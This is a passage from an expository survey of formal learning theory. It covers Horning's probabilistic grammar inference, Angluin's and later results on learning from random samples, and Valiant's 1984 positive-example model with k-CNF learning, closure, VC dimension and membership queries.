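Two years after Gold's article, *A Study of Grammatical Inference* (Horning, 1969) presented a learner built on this kind of reasoning. The learner chooses among probabilistic context-free grammars, which assign a probability to each rule and so to each string they generate. Horning assumed that a program can list the candidate grammars roughly in order of decreasing prior probability, that the learner can compute these priors, and that the examples are drawn independently from the target grammar's distribution. He also excluded ambiguous grammars, which can derive the same string in more than one way.

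The learner scores each grammar by multiplying its prior by the probability of the sample under that grammar, and guesses the grammar with the highest score. The list of grammars is infinite, but the learner needs to check only finitely many of them. It first finds any grammar that generates the whole sample and computes its score. A grammar with a prior below that score cannot score higher, because the probability of the sample is at most 1. Only finitely many grammars have priors at or above that score, so the learner compares just those.

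Horning illustrates the scoring with the ten strings b, bb, aa, baa, aba, baba, abba, bbaa, aabb and bbaba, all of which have an even number of a's. One candidate grammar generates every non-empty string of a's and b's, and another generates only those with an even number of a's. The grammar for all strings is simpler, and Horning's prior makes it 256 times as probable. But the simpler grammar has four equally likely options at each letter, while the other has three, so it gives a string of n letters a probability of 1/4ⁿ instead of 1/3ⁿ. The sample has 32 letters, which makes it (4/3)³², or about 10,000, times as probable under the "even" grammar. After these ten examples, the "even" grammar is roughly 40 times as probable as the grammar for all strings, although both can generate every string in the sample.

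Horning proved that for every ε > 0 there is a sample size beyond which the learner guesses the right grammar with probability at least 1 − ε. (If several grammars produce the same distribution, the one with the highest prior counts as right.) For each rival with a different distribution, the ratio of the sample's probability under the rival to its probability under the target has an expected square root that shrinks by a constant factor with every example. With enough examples, the target is therefore likely to have a higher posterior probability than every rival in any given finite set. Infinitely many rivals remain, but their total prior is so small that probably none of them has a higher posterior than the target.

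A wrong prior delays success but does not prevent it. The draws need not be independent, as long as the frequencies of the strings converge to the grammar's probabilities. Computation is a bigger obstacle, because the number of grammars to check grows exponentially with their complexity. Horning found that his program could infer grammars with three or more grammatical categories in a few minutes only if it first ruled out many candidates by other means.

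### Known and unknown distributions

Horning's learner knows which distribution goes with each candidate. Angluin's report proves that random sampling makes no further classes identifiable if the target may come with any distribution over its members. But if the distributions come from a list that one program can compute, far larger classes become identifiable, including some that Gold had ruled out.

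Gold's class of {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on, together with the set of all natural numbers, shows both effects. Suppose the learner knows that, if the target is the full set, 0 is drawn with probability 1/2 and each later number is half as likely as the one before. After n draws, the learner guesses "all natural numbers" if 4ᵐ ≥ n, where m is the largest number drawn so far, and {0, …, m} otherwise.

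If the target is {0, …, m}, then m eventually appears, and once it has appeared and n exceeds 4ᵐ, the guess is always right. If the target is the full set, the learner is wrong only when all the draws so far are unusually small. After 1,000 draws, for example, it is wrong only if every draw was below 5, which has probability (31/32)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in 100 trillion. In general, the probability of a wrong guess after n draws is less than e^(−√n/2). These probabilities have a finite sum over all n, so with probability 1 the learner is wrong only finitely often.

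Now suppose that each number is only a sixteenth as likely as the one before. Large numbers appear so late that after n draws this learner names a finite set with a probability of at least 1 − 1/n. A more patient learner could cope with this distribution, but an adversary can find one that defeats any given learner:

1. It starts with all the probability on 0. A learner that can identify {0} must, after some number n₁ of draws, guess {0} with a probability of at least 0.9.
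2. The adversary then sets aside a tiny probability for all the larger numbers together, so small that none of them is likely to appear in the first n₁ draws.
3. It gives this probability to 1 and finds a later step n₂ at which the learner probably guesses {0, 1}. It then moves a much tinier share from 1 to the numbers above it, and continues in the same way.

The resulting distribution covers all the natural numbers, but the learner probably names a finite set at steps n₁, n₂ and every later step chosen in this way, so it fails to identify the full set. This follows Gold's strategy, except that new numbers are made rare instead of being delayed. As Kalavasis and colleagues report, Angluin proved that for any unidentifiable class and any learner, there is a distribution on which the learner fails, with probability at least 1/3, to converge to the target. This holds even if the distribution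 must be computable.

The two theorems are compatible because they fix the learner and the distributions in a different order. In the negative theorem, the adversary chooses the distribution after seeing the learner. In the positive one, the list of distributions comes first, and the learner is designed to fit it. No distribution on the list defeats this learner. The list can't include every computable distribution, because no program can list all of them and nothing else.

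Vitányi and Chater (2013), in *Algorithmic Identification of Probabilities*, prove a positive theorem in which the learner identifies the distribution itself with probability 1. They use the strong law of large numbers, by which the frequency of each string in the sample converges to its true probability. A learner can go down a list of candidate distributions and guess the first one that matches the observed frequencies to within a margin, which it slowly reduces. Each wrong distribution earlier in the list eventually falls outside the margin, even if its language properly contains the target language, while the true distribution eventually stays inside.

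The learner can also manage with less information. In *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, Kapur and Bilardi (1992) require only a computable positive lower bound on the probability of each string in each language. The learner uses this bound to decide how long to wait before treating the string's absence as evidence. A variation works if the probabilities fall along a known ordering of the strings. The learner can then use the frequency of one string to judge how often every earlier string should appear if it is in the target.

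### How fast the error falls

Kalavasis and colleagues ask how likely the learner's guess is to be wrong after n random examples drawn from any distribution that fits the target. They prove that for an identifiable class, some learner makes this probability fall almost exponentially as n grows. For an unidentifiable class, no learner can make the probability go to zero for every target and distribution.

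The class of {a} and {a, b} shows why no faster rate is possible. A learner that guesses {a} until b appears is never wrong about {a}. If the target is {a, b} and b has probability 0.1, the learner is wrong after n examples with probability 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 1% at n = 44. Any other learner must eventually guess {a} after a long enough run of a's, or it would fail when {a} is the target. From then on it is wrong about {a, b} whenever no b has appeared, so its probability of error is at least 0.9ⁿ.

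If b has a probability of 0.01, it takes 459 examples to bring the error below 1%, and if b has a probability of 0.001, it takes 4,603. The error falls exponentially in each case, but no fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution, because b could be so rare that it probably won't appear among them. The theorem's constants can therefore depend on the distribution. In an exactly exponential bound of the form C·e^(−cn), the constant c is about 0.105 when b has a probability of 0.1, and about 0.001 when the probability is 0.001.

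The number of examples needed also depends on the target. Suppose the class consists of the sets {0, …, m}, and each example is equally likely to be any member of the target. A learner that guesses the smallest set that fits is wrong until m itself appears. To be right with 99% probability, it needs 44 examples for {0, …, 9} and 4,603 for {0, …, 999}, and the number grows without limit as m increases. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* that a guarantee whose sample size depends on the target is weaker than Valiant's, which requires one sample size to be enough for the whole class.

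Kalavasis and colleagues get their rate for any identifiable class by dividing the sample into batches, running on each batch a learner that succeeds in the limit, and taking a vote. For any given distribution, some batch size makes the learner right on most batches. With batches of that size, the chance that the vote goes wrong falls exponentially with the number of batches. But the right size depends on the unknown distribution, so the batches have to grow slowly as the sample size n grows. The number of batches then grows a little more slowly than n, so the rate is only almost exponential.

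The same vote helps to prove the negative half. Showing that a learner makes infinitely many errors isn't enough, because its error probability could still go to zero. This happens if it errs at step n with probability 1/n, independently of the other steps. But if a learner's error probability settled below 1/2, voting would turn it into a learner whose error probability falls almost exponentially, and which therefore makes only finitely many errors with probability 1. Kalavasis and colleagues rule this out for unidentifiable classes by strengthening Angluin's theorem to show that the learner names a wrong language infinitely often with probability at least 1/3. Charikar and colleagues prove a corresponding division for learners that make k guesses at a time.

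When examples are labeled, drawing them at random can make a class learnable even if it is unlearnable against an adversary. Kalavasis and colleagues mention the class of sets that each contain all real numbers above some cutoff. An adversary can force endless mistakes from a learner that must predict each label before seeing it, but a learner given random labeled examples can estimate the cutoff well.

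### Predicting without identifying

Successive sentences in a conversation are not independent draws, so Chater and Vitányi use a model in which each sentence may depend on everything before it. They assume only that some computer program, supplied with random coin flips, produces the whole stream of examples, which they encode as 0s and 1s. But they also allow the learner unlimited data and computation, and assume that the stream contains no ungrammatical sentences.

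Their learner favors short programs. It considers every input that would make a general-purpose computer produce the data so far, and gives an input of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). If λ(x) is the total weight of the inputs whose output begins with x, then after seeing x the learner predicts that the next bit is 0 with probability λ(x0)/λ(x).

Ray Solomonoff proved in 1978 that these predictions converge to the true probabilities. Let μ be the true distribution and K(μ) the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The expected squared errors, summed over an infinite stream, total at most (ln 2 / 2)·K(μ). For a source with a 1,000-bit program, that limit is about 347. The expected squared error can therefore be 0.01 or more, a typical error of at least 0.1 in the predicted probability, at no more than about 35,000 positions.

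The proof uses the bound λ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ))·μ(x), which holds because one way to produce x is to begin with the shortest program for μ. Encoding the data with a code designed for λ, instead of the ideal code for μ, therefore takes at most K(μ) extra bits on average, however long the data. Every poor prediction accounts for some of these extra bits.

Chater and Vitányi use the same argument to limit overgeneralization. Suppose the stream consists only of a's, and a learner keeps giving b a probability of 0.1. Each a then takes log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15, extra bits to encode. No example contradicts the learner, but the excess grows without limit, so the learner that favors short programs can't keep doing this. In general, the expected probability it gives to ungrammatical next words has a finite sum over an infinite stream. A grammar that permits everything is very short, but it gains little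 weight because it doesn't shorten the encoding of the data.

A learner can predict well without identifying the language. The learner outputs probabilities, not a grammar, and it never gives any continuation a probability of exactly zero, so the target can't be recovered as the set of strings it considers possible. Even a learner that does name a language can name the wrong one and still predict well. If each natural number is a sixteenth as likely as the one before, a learner that always guesses {0, …, m}, where m is the largest number seen so far, is wrong about the language at every step. But the numbers it leaves out have a total probability of only 1/16^(m+1), which soon makes almost no difference to its predictions. Chater and Vitányi defend the weaker criterion of good prediction by arguing that native speakers disagree about infinitely many sentences, most of which nobody will ever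 say.

Programs can approximate λ, but none can compute it exactly. The theorem therefore shows that the examples contain enough information for good prediction, but not that any real learner could extract it. Chater and Vitányi leave open how well a learner would do with the shortest description it can find.

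## Valiant's 1984 model: random positive examples and no false positives

Valiant wanted learners that a machine could run in practice. He defined learning as acquiring a program for a task by any means other than explicit programming, and asked which classes a learner can provably acquire in polynomial time. By contrast, no program can compute the predictions that Chater and Vitányi study, and Horning's program was slow even on small grammars.

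Valiant's targets are sets of Boolean vectors. A vector such as 110 describes an object by three yes-or-no attributes, x₁, x₂ and x₃. A logical formula defines the set of vectors that make it true. For instance, the formula "x₁ and not-x₃" defines the set {100, 110}.

### The model as published

The learner gets data from a routine called EXAMPLES, which returns a random member of the target, drawn from a fixed but unknown distribution. The learner may also have a routine called ORACLE, which answers membership queries by reporting whether a vector the learner chooses belongs to the target.

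With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must output a hypothesis that has no false positives and misses a new random positive example with probability at most ε. This must hold for every target in the class and every distribution over the target's members. The learner's running time must be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of variables and the size of the target's formula. Valiant used one parameter for both ε and δ, and he required a proper learner, whose hypothesis belongs to the class.

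Valiant chose these two sources to give the teacher neither too much power nor too little. A teacher who could choose the sequence of examples could encode the program in binary, using one vector for 0 and another for 1. But a learner with only membership queries could face an exponential search, because the target might contain just one of the 2ⁿ vectors.

Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* that Valiant's article describes a different model from PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which many textbooks credit the article with introducing. A PAC learner sees both positive and negative examples, and its hypothesis may have a small share of false positives and false negatives.

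Hanneke and colleagues quote Valiant's defense of the one-sided version from another of his 1984 papers, "Deductive learning". When discussing how the attributes of elephants are distributed, he wrote, "we may prefer not discussing the distribution of the attributes of non-elephants". We can sensibly ask what share of elephants have tusks, but the share of non-elephants with tusks depends on whether we count mice, teapots or clouds, and how many of each. Without a distribution over non-members, we cannot measure whether a hypothesis has few false positives, but we can still require that it have none.

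Valiant also imagines a robot that has a suitable formula for recognizing elephants and teaches other robots by exclaiming "elephant" whenever one appears. The robots will then agree about nearly all the elephants they are likely to meet, but may disagree about kinds that never occur. Valiant suggests that thought experiments about such unnatural cases may therefore be meaningless.

### Learning by deleting clauses

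The robots' formula has to be a *k-CNF formula*, which is a list of conditions that must all hold. Each condition, or *clause*, joins at most k literals with "or", and a *literal* is a variable or its negation. For example, "(x₁ or not-x₂) and (x₂ or x₃)" is a 2-CNF formula. Valiant's algorithm for this class needs no membership queries:

1. It starts with every possible clause of at most k literals.
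2. For each example, it deletes every clause that the example violates.
3. It outputs the formula that requires all the remaining clauses.

With k = 1, each clause is a single literal. The table shows the algorithm on three variables and the examples 110 and 100.

| Example | Clauses deleted | Clauses remaining | Vectors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | none | x₁, not-x₁, x₂, not-x₂, x₃, not-x₃ | none |
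| 110 | not-x₁, not-x₂, x₃ | x₁, x₂, not-x₃ | 110 |
| 100 | x₂ | x₁, not-x₃ | 110, 100 |

The first formula contradicts itself, so it accepts nothing. Each deletion removes a condition, so the set of accepted vectors can only grow. If the target is "x₁", the final hypothesis wrongly rejects 101 and 111. This error matters only if those vectors are common, in which case the learner will probably see one soon and delete not-x₃.

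The user has to choose k, and if it is too small, the learner overgeneralizes. Suppose there are two variables, the target is "exactly one of x₁ and x₂", and the examples are 10 and 01. With k = 1, the examples delete all four literals, and the learner accepts every vector, including 00 and 11. With k = 2, the clauses "x₁ or x₂" and "not-x₁ or not-x₂" remain, and together they define the target.

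Valiant also allowed examples with unknown attributes. The example 1∗0 is positive only if both 100 and 110 belong to the target. The learner keeps a clause only if the known values make it true, so after this one example it keeps x₁ and not-x₃.

### Why there are no false positives

Suppose a k-CNF formula defines the target. Every positive example satisfies all the formula's clauses, so the learner never deletes them. The hypothesis therefore always contains these clauses, possibly along with others. Any vector that satisfies the hypothesis also satisfies the formula, so it belongs to the target.

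This argument doesn't use probability. It holds after any number of examples, in any order, even if an adversary chooses them. The random draws are needed only to limit the false negatives.

### How many examples are enough

As long as the hypothesis misses more than ε of the positives, each new example has a probability above ε of falling outside it. Whenever one does, the learner deletes at least one clause. There are fewer than S = (2n)ᵏ⁺¹ clauses over n variables, so this can happen fewer than S times.

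Valiant proves that if an event has probability at least ε in each trial, whatever happened before, then the probability that it occurs fewer than S times in 2(S + ln(1/ε))/ε trials is below ε. If the hypothesis still missed too much after that many examples, clause deletions would have occurred fewer than S times even though each example had a probability above ε of causing one. This has probability below ε, so the learner succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε.

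Valiant illustrates this with an urn that contains S types of marble in unknown proportions. If there are 10 types, 2,921 draws are enough to give a 99% chance of finding types that together make up at least 99% of the marbles. The draws may still miss some rare types.

A simpler argument shows that fewer examples are enough. Any particular hypothesis that misses more than ε of the positives contains all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. A learner that starts with N clauses can finish with at most 2ᴺ hypotheses, so the probability that it finishes with a bad one is at most 2ᴺ(1 − ε)ᵐ. This is at most δ when m is at least (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε. *Some Results on Learning* (Natarajan, 1989) uses a bound of this kind, based on the number of sets in the class.

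The table compares the two bounds when ε and δ are both 1%. It leaves out clauses that are always true, such as "x₁ or not-x₁".

| Variables | k | Clauses | Valiant's bound | Bound from counting hypotheses | Possible vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 8,100 | 880 | 8 |
| 20 | 1 | 40 | 321,000 | 3,200 | about 1 million |
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 8 million | 14,300 | about 10³⁰ |
| 20 | 3 | 9,920 | 512 million | 688,000 | about 1 million |

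Valiant's bound is far too high to be a practical guide. With three variables it requires 8,100 examples, although there are only eight vectors. But both bounds are polynomial in n when k is fixed, and neither depends on the distribution or on which set in the class is the target. With 100 variables and k = 1, about 14,300 examples are enough, although there are 2^100 vectors.

The number of clauses grows roughly as nᵏ, so the method is practical only for small k. Valiant did not know of a polynomial-time method for CNF formulas whose clauses can be any length.

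### The closure rule

The clauses that remain at the end are exactly those that every example satisfies. Any k-CNF formula that accepts the whole sample contains only such clauses, so the learner's output is the intersection of all k-CNF sets that contain the sample.

This suggests a rule for any class. The learner outputs the *closure* of the sample, which is the intersection of all the sets in the class that contain the sample. In the class of sets of multiples, for example, the sets that contain both 12 and 18 are the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and 6. Their intersection is the set of multiples of 6.

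The closure never contains a false positive, because the target is one of the sets in the intersection. Hanneke and colleagues note that, without queries, a valid learner cannot output anything larger. If an item is outside the closure, some set in the class contains all the examples but not that item, and that set may be the target.

The closure does not always belong to the class, which is a problem for a proper learner. Natarajan proved that, without queries, a proper learner needs a class that is closed under intersection, meaning that any nonempty intersection of two sets in the class is also in the class. Suppose two sets in the class have a nonempty intersection that is not in the class. If examples are drawn uniformly from this intersection and ε is small enough, an acceptable hypothesis must contain the whole intersection. It must also lie inside both sets, because either could be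 the target. The only such hypothesis is the intersection itself, which a proper learner cannot output.

The class of *k-term DNF* formulas, for example, fails this test. These formulas join at most k terms with "or", and each term joins literals with "and". With k = 2, the class contains "x₁ or x₂" and "x₃ or x₄". A vector satisfies both formulas if it satisfies "(x₁ or x₂) and (x₃ or x₄)", which takes four terms to write in DNF.

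A learner that can output a formula from outside the class avoids this problem. Every k-term DNF formula is equivalent to some k-CNF formula, so Valiant's algorithm can learn the set that the DNF formula defines. For example, "(a and b) or (c and d)" is true exactly when the four clauses "a or c", "a or d", "b or c" and "b or d" are all true. Liśkiewicz, Lutter and Reischuk, in *Proper Learning of k-term DNF Formulas from Satisfying Assignments*, observe that the k-CNF version may be useless in some applications. They found an efficient proper learner for each fixed k, but it requires a limit on how much more likely one vector can be than another.

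### VC dimension and intersection closure

Counting hypotheses gives no bound when there are infinitely many of them. Learning theorists instead use the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every subset of those points, some hypothesis in the class includes that subset and excludes the rest. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

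The finite intervals of integers, such as {3, 4, 5, 6, 7}, shatter the points 3 and 7. The interval from 3 to 7 contains both points, {3} contains only 3, {7} contains only 7, and {5} contains neither. Intervals cannot shatter any three points, because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. The VC dimension of the class is therefore 2.

A class is PAC learnable when its VC dimension is finite. In Valiant's model without queries, the learner outputs intersections of sets in the class, so learnability depends on the class's *intersection closure*, which contains all its sets and their finite intersections. Hanneke and colleagues describe a theorem, developed by Natarajan, Shvaytser and Kivinen between 1987 and 1995, that a class is learnable in this model exactly when its intersection closure has finite VC dimension. Every class of Boolean vectors is finite, so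 there the condition is that this VC dimension grows at most polynomially with the number of variables. The theorem concerns the number of examples, so it places no limit on computing time and allows hypotheses from outside the class.

To see why a finite VC dimension d is enough, take a smallest subset T of the sample with the same closure as the whole sample. No point of T is in the closure of the others, since otherwise we could remove it without changing the closure. The closure of any subset of T therefore contains no other points of T. The intersection closure thus realizes every pattern on T, so T has at most d points.

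The closure of the whole sample is therefore the closure of some d of the examples. If the closure of a particular d examples misses more than ε of the positives, the other m − d examples all fall inside it with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ᵈ. There are fewer than mᵈ ways to choose the d examples, so the learner's probability of failure is below mᵈ(1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ᵈ. As m grows, this bound goes to zero, because the second factor shrinks exponentially while the first grows only polynomially. The number of examples that brings the bound below δ depends only on d, ε and δ, even if the class is infinite.

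### The one-centered star number

*The Star Number and Eluder Dimension* (Hanneke, 2024) shows that the VC dimension of the intersection closure equals the *one-centered star number* of the original class, so we can find it without working out any intersections. That number is the largest number of points such that some set in the class contains them all and, for each point, some set in the class contains all the others but not that one.

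If the class has such sets for n points, its intersection closure shatters those points, because intersecting the sets can pick out any subset of the points. For example, to keep only the first and third of four points, we intersect the set that leaves out the second with the one that leaves out the fourth.

Conversely, suppose the intersection closure shatters n points. For each point, some intersection leaves out that point and contains all the others. At least one of the sets in this intersection also leaves out the point, and that set contains all the others because the intersection does. Another intersection contains all n points, and so does every set that forms it.

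An unlimited star number makes learning impossible. Suppose the examples are drawn uniformly at random from N such points, and the learner has seen m of them. It cannot safely include any other point, because some set in the class contains all the examples but leaves that point out. If the target contains all N points, a cautious hypothesis misses at least (N − m)/N of them, which is 99% when N = 100m. Because N can be arbitrarily large, no fixed number of examples is enough.

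### Rectangles, half-planes and disjunctions

Rectangles in the plane with horizontal and vertical sides are learnable. Any nonempty intersection of two such rectangles is also a rectangle, so the closure of a sample is the smallest rectangle that contains it. The leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest examples determine this rectangle. At least one of any five points therefore lies in the smallest rectangle around the others, which means that no five points can be shattered. Four points arranged in a diamond can be shattered, so the VC dimension is 4.

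If the bound above uses the exact number of ways to choose four examples, it shows that 223 examples are enough for ε = 10% and δ = 1%. This holds for a rectangle of any size and position, and for any distribution of examples inside it.

Half-planes, the sets of points on one side of a straight line, have a VC dimension of only 3. But for any number of points on a circle, some half-plane contains them all, and a line can separate any one of them from the rest. The one-centered star number is therefore infinite, and half-planes are not learnable without queries.

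The closure rule fails completely here if the target contains the whole circle and the examples are drawn uniformly from the circle. The rule's hypothesis is the intersection of all the half-planes that contain the sample, which is the polygon with the examples as its corners. This polygon touches the circle only at its corners, so the next example falls outside it with probability 1, no matter how many examples the rule has already seen.

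The same test answers a question Valiant left open, which was whether monotone DNF formulas, which contain no negations, are learnable from positive examples alone. He wrote that a positive answer would be especially significant. Liśkiewicz and colleagues report that a theorem of Natarajan's rules out efficient proper learning. Even the simplest monotone formulas, such as "x₃ or x₄", are not learnable without queries.

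With four variables, for instance, six vectors have exactly two 1s. The formula "x₃ or x₄" rejects 1100 but accepts the other five. For each of those five, a similar formula rejects that vector and accepts the rest. The formula "x₁ or x₂ or x₃ or x₄" accepts all six, so the star number is at least 6. With 20 variables, the same argument applies to the 184,756 vectors with exactly ten 1s, so the star number is at least 184,756. This bound grows exponentially with the number of variables, although the VC dimension of these "or" formulas equals the number of variables.

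By contrast, Valiant's algorithm with k = 1 can learn formulas that join any number of literals with "and". A positive example of an "and" formula shows that every literal in it is true, but a positive example of an "or" formula shows only that at least one is. The algorithm can also learn "or" formulas with at most k literals, for a fixed k, because each one is a single clause.

### Gold's and Valiant's models compared

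The two models make different demands on the learner. The table compares Gold's model with Valiant's when there are no membership queries.

| | Gold's model with texts | Valiant's model without queries |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the data | any order, including an adversary's | independent random draws from an unknown distribution |
| Members that never appear | none, since the text lists every member | possible, since a member may have probability zero |
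| Final answer | exactly the target | no false positives, and at most a share ε of the positives missing |
| Earlier overgeneralization | allowed, if the learner corrects it | not relevant, since the learner gives one answer |
| Number of examples | finite, but with no limit known in advance | limited in advance for the whole class |
| Computing time | any finite time | polynomial |

Valiant's learner can leave out a rare member because the distribution that produces the examples is also used to measure error. A member too rare to appear in a large sample also adds little to the error. Gold's learner, by contrast, must eventually get every member right, however late it appears.

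The limit on computing time makes some classes unlearnable even when the examples contain enough information. Valiant's example is a cipher that is quick to compute but that no attacker can work out, even after seeing encryptions of messages they chose. If such ciphers exist, some functions are easy to compute but impossible to learn in polynomial time.

Ignoring computing time, neither model is harder than the other in every case. The next table applies both models to classes of sets of numbers. Valiant's original model covers only Boolean vectors, so the last column uses a version, described by Hanneke and colleagues, that extends it to any domain. In this version, the number of examples may depend on ε and δ but not on the target or the distribution.

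| Class | VC dimension | One-centered star number | Identifiable from text | Learnable in Valiant's model without queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite intervals of integers | 2 | 2 | yes | yes |
| {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2}, …, and all natural numbers | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| All finite sets of integers | infinite | infinite | yes | no |
| All integers, and every set that lacks exactly one | 1 | infinite | no | no |

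For finite intervals, one learner succeeds in both models by guessing the smallest interval that contains all the examples. On a text, both endpoints eventually appear, and the guess never changes after that. On random examples, the guess can miss only numbers near the ends of the interval. The bound used for rectangles, with d = 2, shows that 132 examples are enough for ε = 10% and δ = 1%.

The initial segments {0, …, n} form an increasing chain whose union is the set of all natural numbers, so Gold's theorem rules out identification in the limit for the class containing the segments and their union. In Valiant's model, the learner can output {0, …, M}, where M is the largest number it has seen. If the target is the set of all natural numbers, this answer is never exactly right, but it misses only the numbers above M. The learner fails only if those numbers have a total probability above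 ε, which happens with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ after m draws. For ε = δ = 1%, 459 examples are enough for every target and distribution. By contrast, no fixed number of examples is enough to identify every initial segment exactly.

For finite sets, Gold's learner can guess the set of examples it has seen so far and wait for the remaining members, however many there are. Valiant's learner must stop after a number of examples fixed in advance. If it stops after 1,000 and the target is a set of 100,000 equally likely numbers, it has seen at most 1% of them. Adding any others would risk false positives, because every finite set that contains the examples is a possible target. If no set has more than S members, however, the star number is S and the class is learnable. Valiant's urn with S types of marble is an example.

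The class containing the set of all integers and every set formed by removing one integer from it is unlearnable in both models. In Gold's model, no finite sample can show that no integer is missing. In Valiant's model, any unseen integer might be the missing one, so a learner that avoids false positives can accept only the integers in its sample. If the target is the set of all integers and the examples are drawn uniformly from a large enough finite subset, the learner misses nearly all the positives. The VC dimension of the class is only 1, because no set in it leaves out two integers. But the star number is infinite, because for any finite set of integers, the full set contains all of them and, for each one, another set in the class leaves out only that integer.

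Removing the full set from this class makes it identifiable from text but does not make it learnable in Valiant's model. The learner that succeeds on texts may wrongly include the missing integer for a while, but a learner in Valiant's model has to stop and answer after a fixed number of examples. The star number of the deletions is still infinite, because every finite set of integers is contained in some deletion.

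## What membership queries add in Valiant's model

A learner can't learn formulas such as "x₃ or x₄" from positive examples alone, because it can't tell which 1s made an example positive. With membership queries, it can find out by changing the example and asking whether the result still belongs to the target. Valiant used queries this way to learn *monotone DNF formulas*, which join terms such as "x₁ and x₂" with "or" and contain no negations.

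### Switching off one variable at a time

The learner starts with a formula that accepts nothing, and it ignores any example that its current formula already accepts. From every other example it extracts a new term:

1. It takes the variables that are 1 in the example and switches them to 0 one at a time.
2. After each switch, it asks whether the new vector belongs to the target. If so, the variable stays at 0. If not, the learner switches it back to 1.
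3. It joins the variables that are still 1 with "and" and adds this term to its formula.

Suppose the target is "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)" and the first example is 1111.

| Variable switched off | Query | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0111 | yes | x₁ stays off |
| x₂ | 0011 | yes | x₂ stays off |
| x₃ | 0001 | no | x₃ goes back on |
| x₄ | 0010 | no | x₄ goes back on |

The new term is "x₃ and x₄". The example 1101 does not satisfy it, so if 1101 comes up later, the same procedure produces "x₁ and x₂", which completes the formula.

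The learner never accepts a negative vector. For each term it finds, the vector with only that term's variables switched on is positive, and in a monotone formula, switching on more variables cannot make a positive vector negative. The learner also never finds the same term twice, because it ignores examples that its terms already accept. If the target has r terms and n variables, it therefore makes at most rn queries. The number of examples it needs is the same as for an urn with r types of marble. For ten terms, 20 variables and an error of 1%, 2,921 examples and 200 queries are enough.

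Valiant extended the method to DNF formulas with negations, but the oracle then has to answer harder questions. The learner marks an attribute as unknown, instead of switching it to 0, and asks whether the vector is positive for every setting of the unknown attributes. Answering this is NP-hard even given the formula. Valiant also gave a method that uses no examples and exactly identifies any formula in which each variable occurs once. This method needs still stronger oracles, including one that reports whether every term with a variable from one group also has a variable from another.

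### Questions that can replace the sample

In 2026, Hanneke and colleagues worked out exactly which classes are learnable with queries when the domain is finite. The learner may use any amount of computing time and may output sets from outside the class. For vectors of n variables, the numbers of examples and queries must both be polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. Without this limit, every class would be learnable, because the learner could ask about all 2ⁿ vectors.

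Their condition uses the *version space*, the set of all members of the class that are consistent with the data so far. An *adaptive-query compression scheme* for a sample is a plan for asking membership queries, in which each query may depend on the earlier answers. For every target that contains the sample, every set in the class that is consistent with the answers must also contain the whole sample. The size of the scheme is the largest number of queries it may ask.

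For example, suppose the class consists of intervals of integers and the sample is 3, 5, 8, 12. Two questions, about 3 and 12, are enough to certify the sample, because both answers are yes and every interval that contains 3 and 12 also contains 5 and 8. The answers don't identify the target, which could be the interval from 3 to 12 or from 1 to 20.

Hanneke and colleagues proved that a class of Boolean vectors is learnable in Valiant's model if and only if every sample that fits some member of the class has such a scheme of size polynomial in n. The theorem also holds for any finite domain, with the logarithm of the domain's size in place of n.

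If a class is learnable without queries, the scheme needs to query only members of the sample, as with 3 and 12. The answers to these queries are always yes, so the learner doesn't need an oracle.

PAC learning has a similar theory, in which the learner keeps some of the data instead of asking questions. In an ordinary compression scheme, as Chernikov (2026) describes it in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes*, the learner keeps a small part of the sample, possibly with some extra information, and a fixed rule uses this to reconstruct a hypothesis that fits the whole sample. The required size depends only on the VC dimension, and *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (2026) reduces it to roughly the square of that dimension. In Valiant's model, every class would meet this condition, even an unlearnable one, because all the examples are positive and the rule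 "label everything positive" recovers their labels without keeping any examples.

### Why the questions must depend on the answers

An example adapted from Hanneke and colleagues shows the disadvantage of a fixed list of questions. The items are the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, each in a white and a black copy. For each i, the class has a set Hᵢ that contains every white number except i, and every black number from i upwards. If the sample consists of all the even white numbers, then i must be odd.

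A learner that uses earlier answers can find i with 20 questions about black numbers by halving the range of possibilities each time. A list of questions fixed in advance would need at least 500,000. For every odd i, the list must include a question that distinguishes Hᵢ from Hᵢ₋₁ and one that distinguishes Hᵢ from Hᵢ₊₁, because each of these neighbors lacks an even white number. That makes nearly a million requirements, and each question can meet at most two.

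### The two halves of the proof

Suppose every sample has a scheme with at most q questions. The learner draws its examples, asks the scheme's questions and outputs the closure, which is the intersection of all the sets consistent with the answers. The output has no false positives because the target is one of those sets, and it contains the whole sample because each of those sets does.

Hanneke and colleagues limit the false negatives by counting the possible outputs. Each question concerns one of 2ⁿ vectors and has two possible answers, so there are at most 2^((n+1)(q+1)) different records of questions and answers. Each record determines one output, so the bound from counting hypotheses gives a sufficient number of examples. With 20 variables, 20 questions and ε = δ = 1%, about 31,000 examples are enough, however many sets the class contains.

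Conversely, suppose a learner succeeds on the class. To build a scheme for a sample S, we run this learner on random draws from S and require only that its output contain a third of S. The learner would have produced the same output for any other set consistent with the same examples and answers. If it succeeds for that set too, the output must also lie inside that set. The examples and answers therefore certify a third of S.

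A learner with a small probability of failure might fail on different runs for different targets. Hanneke and colleagues avoid this by making the probability so small, relative to the number of sets in the class, that at least one run must succeed for every possible target at once. This takes only polynomially many extra queries. They fix such a run and turn its examples into queries whose answer is yes for every possible target. The scheme then repeats the process on the part of S that it has not yet certified. Each round leaves at most two thirds of that part uncertified, so 35 rounds are enough for a sample of a million.

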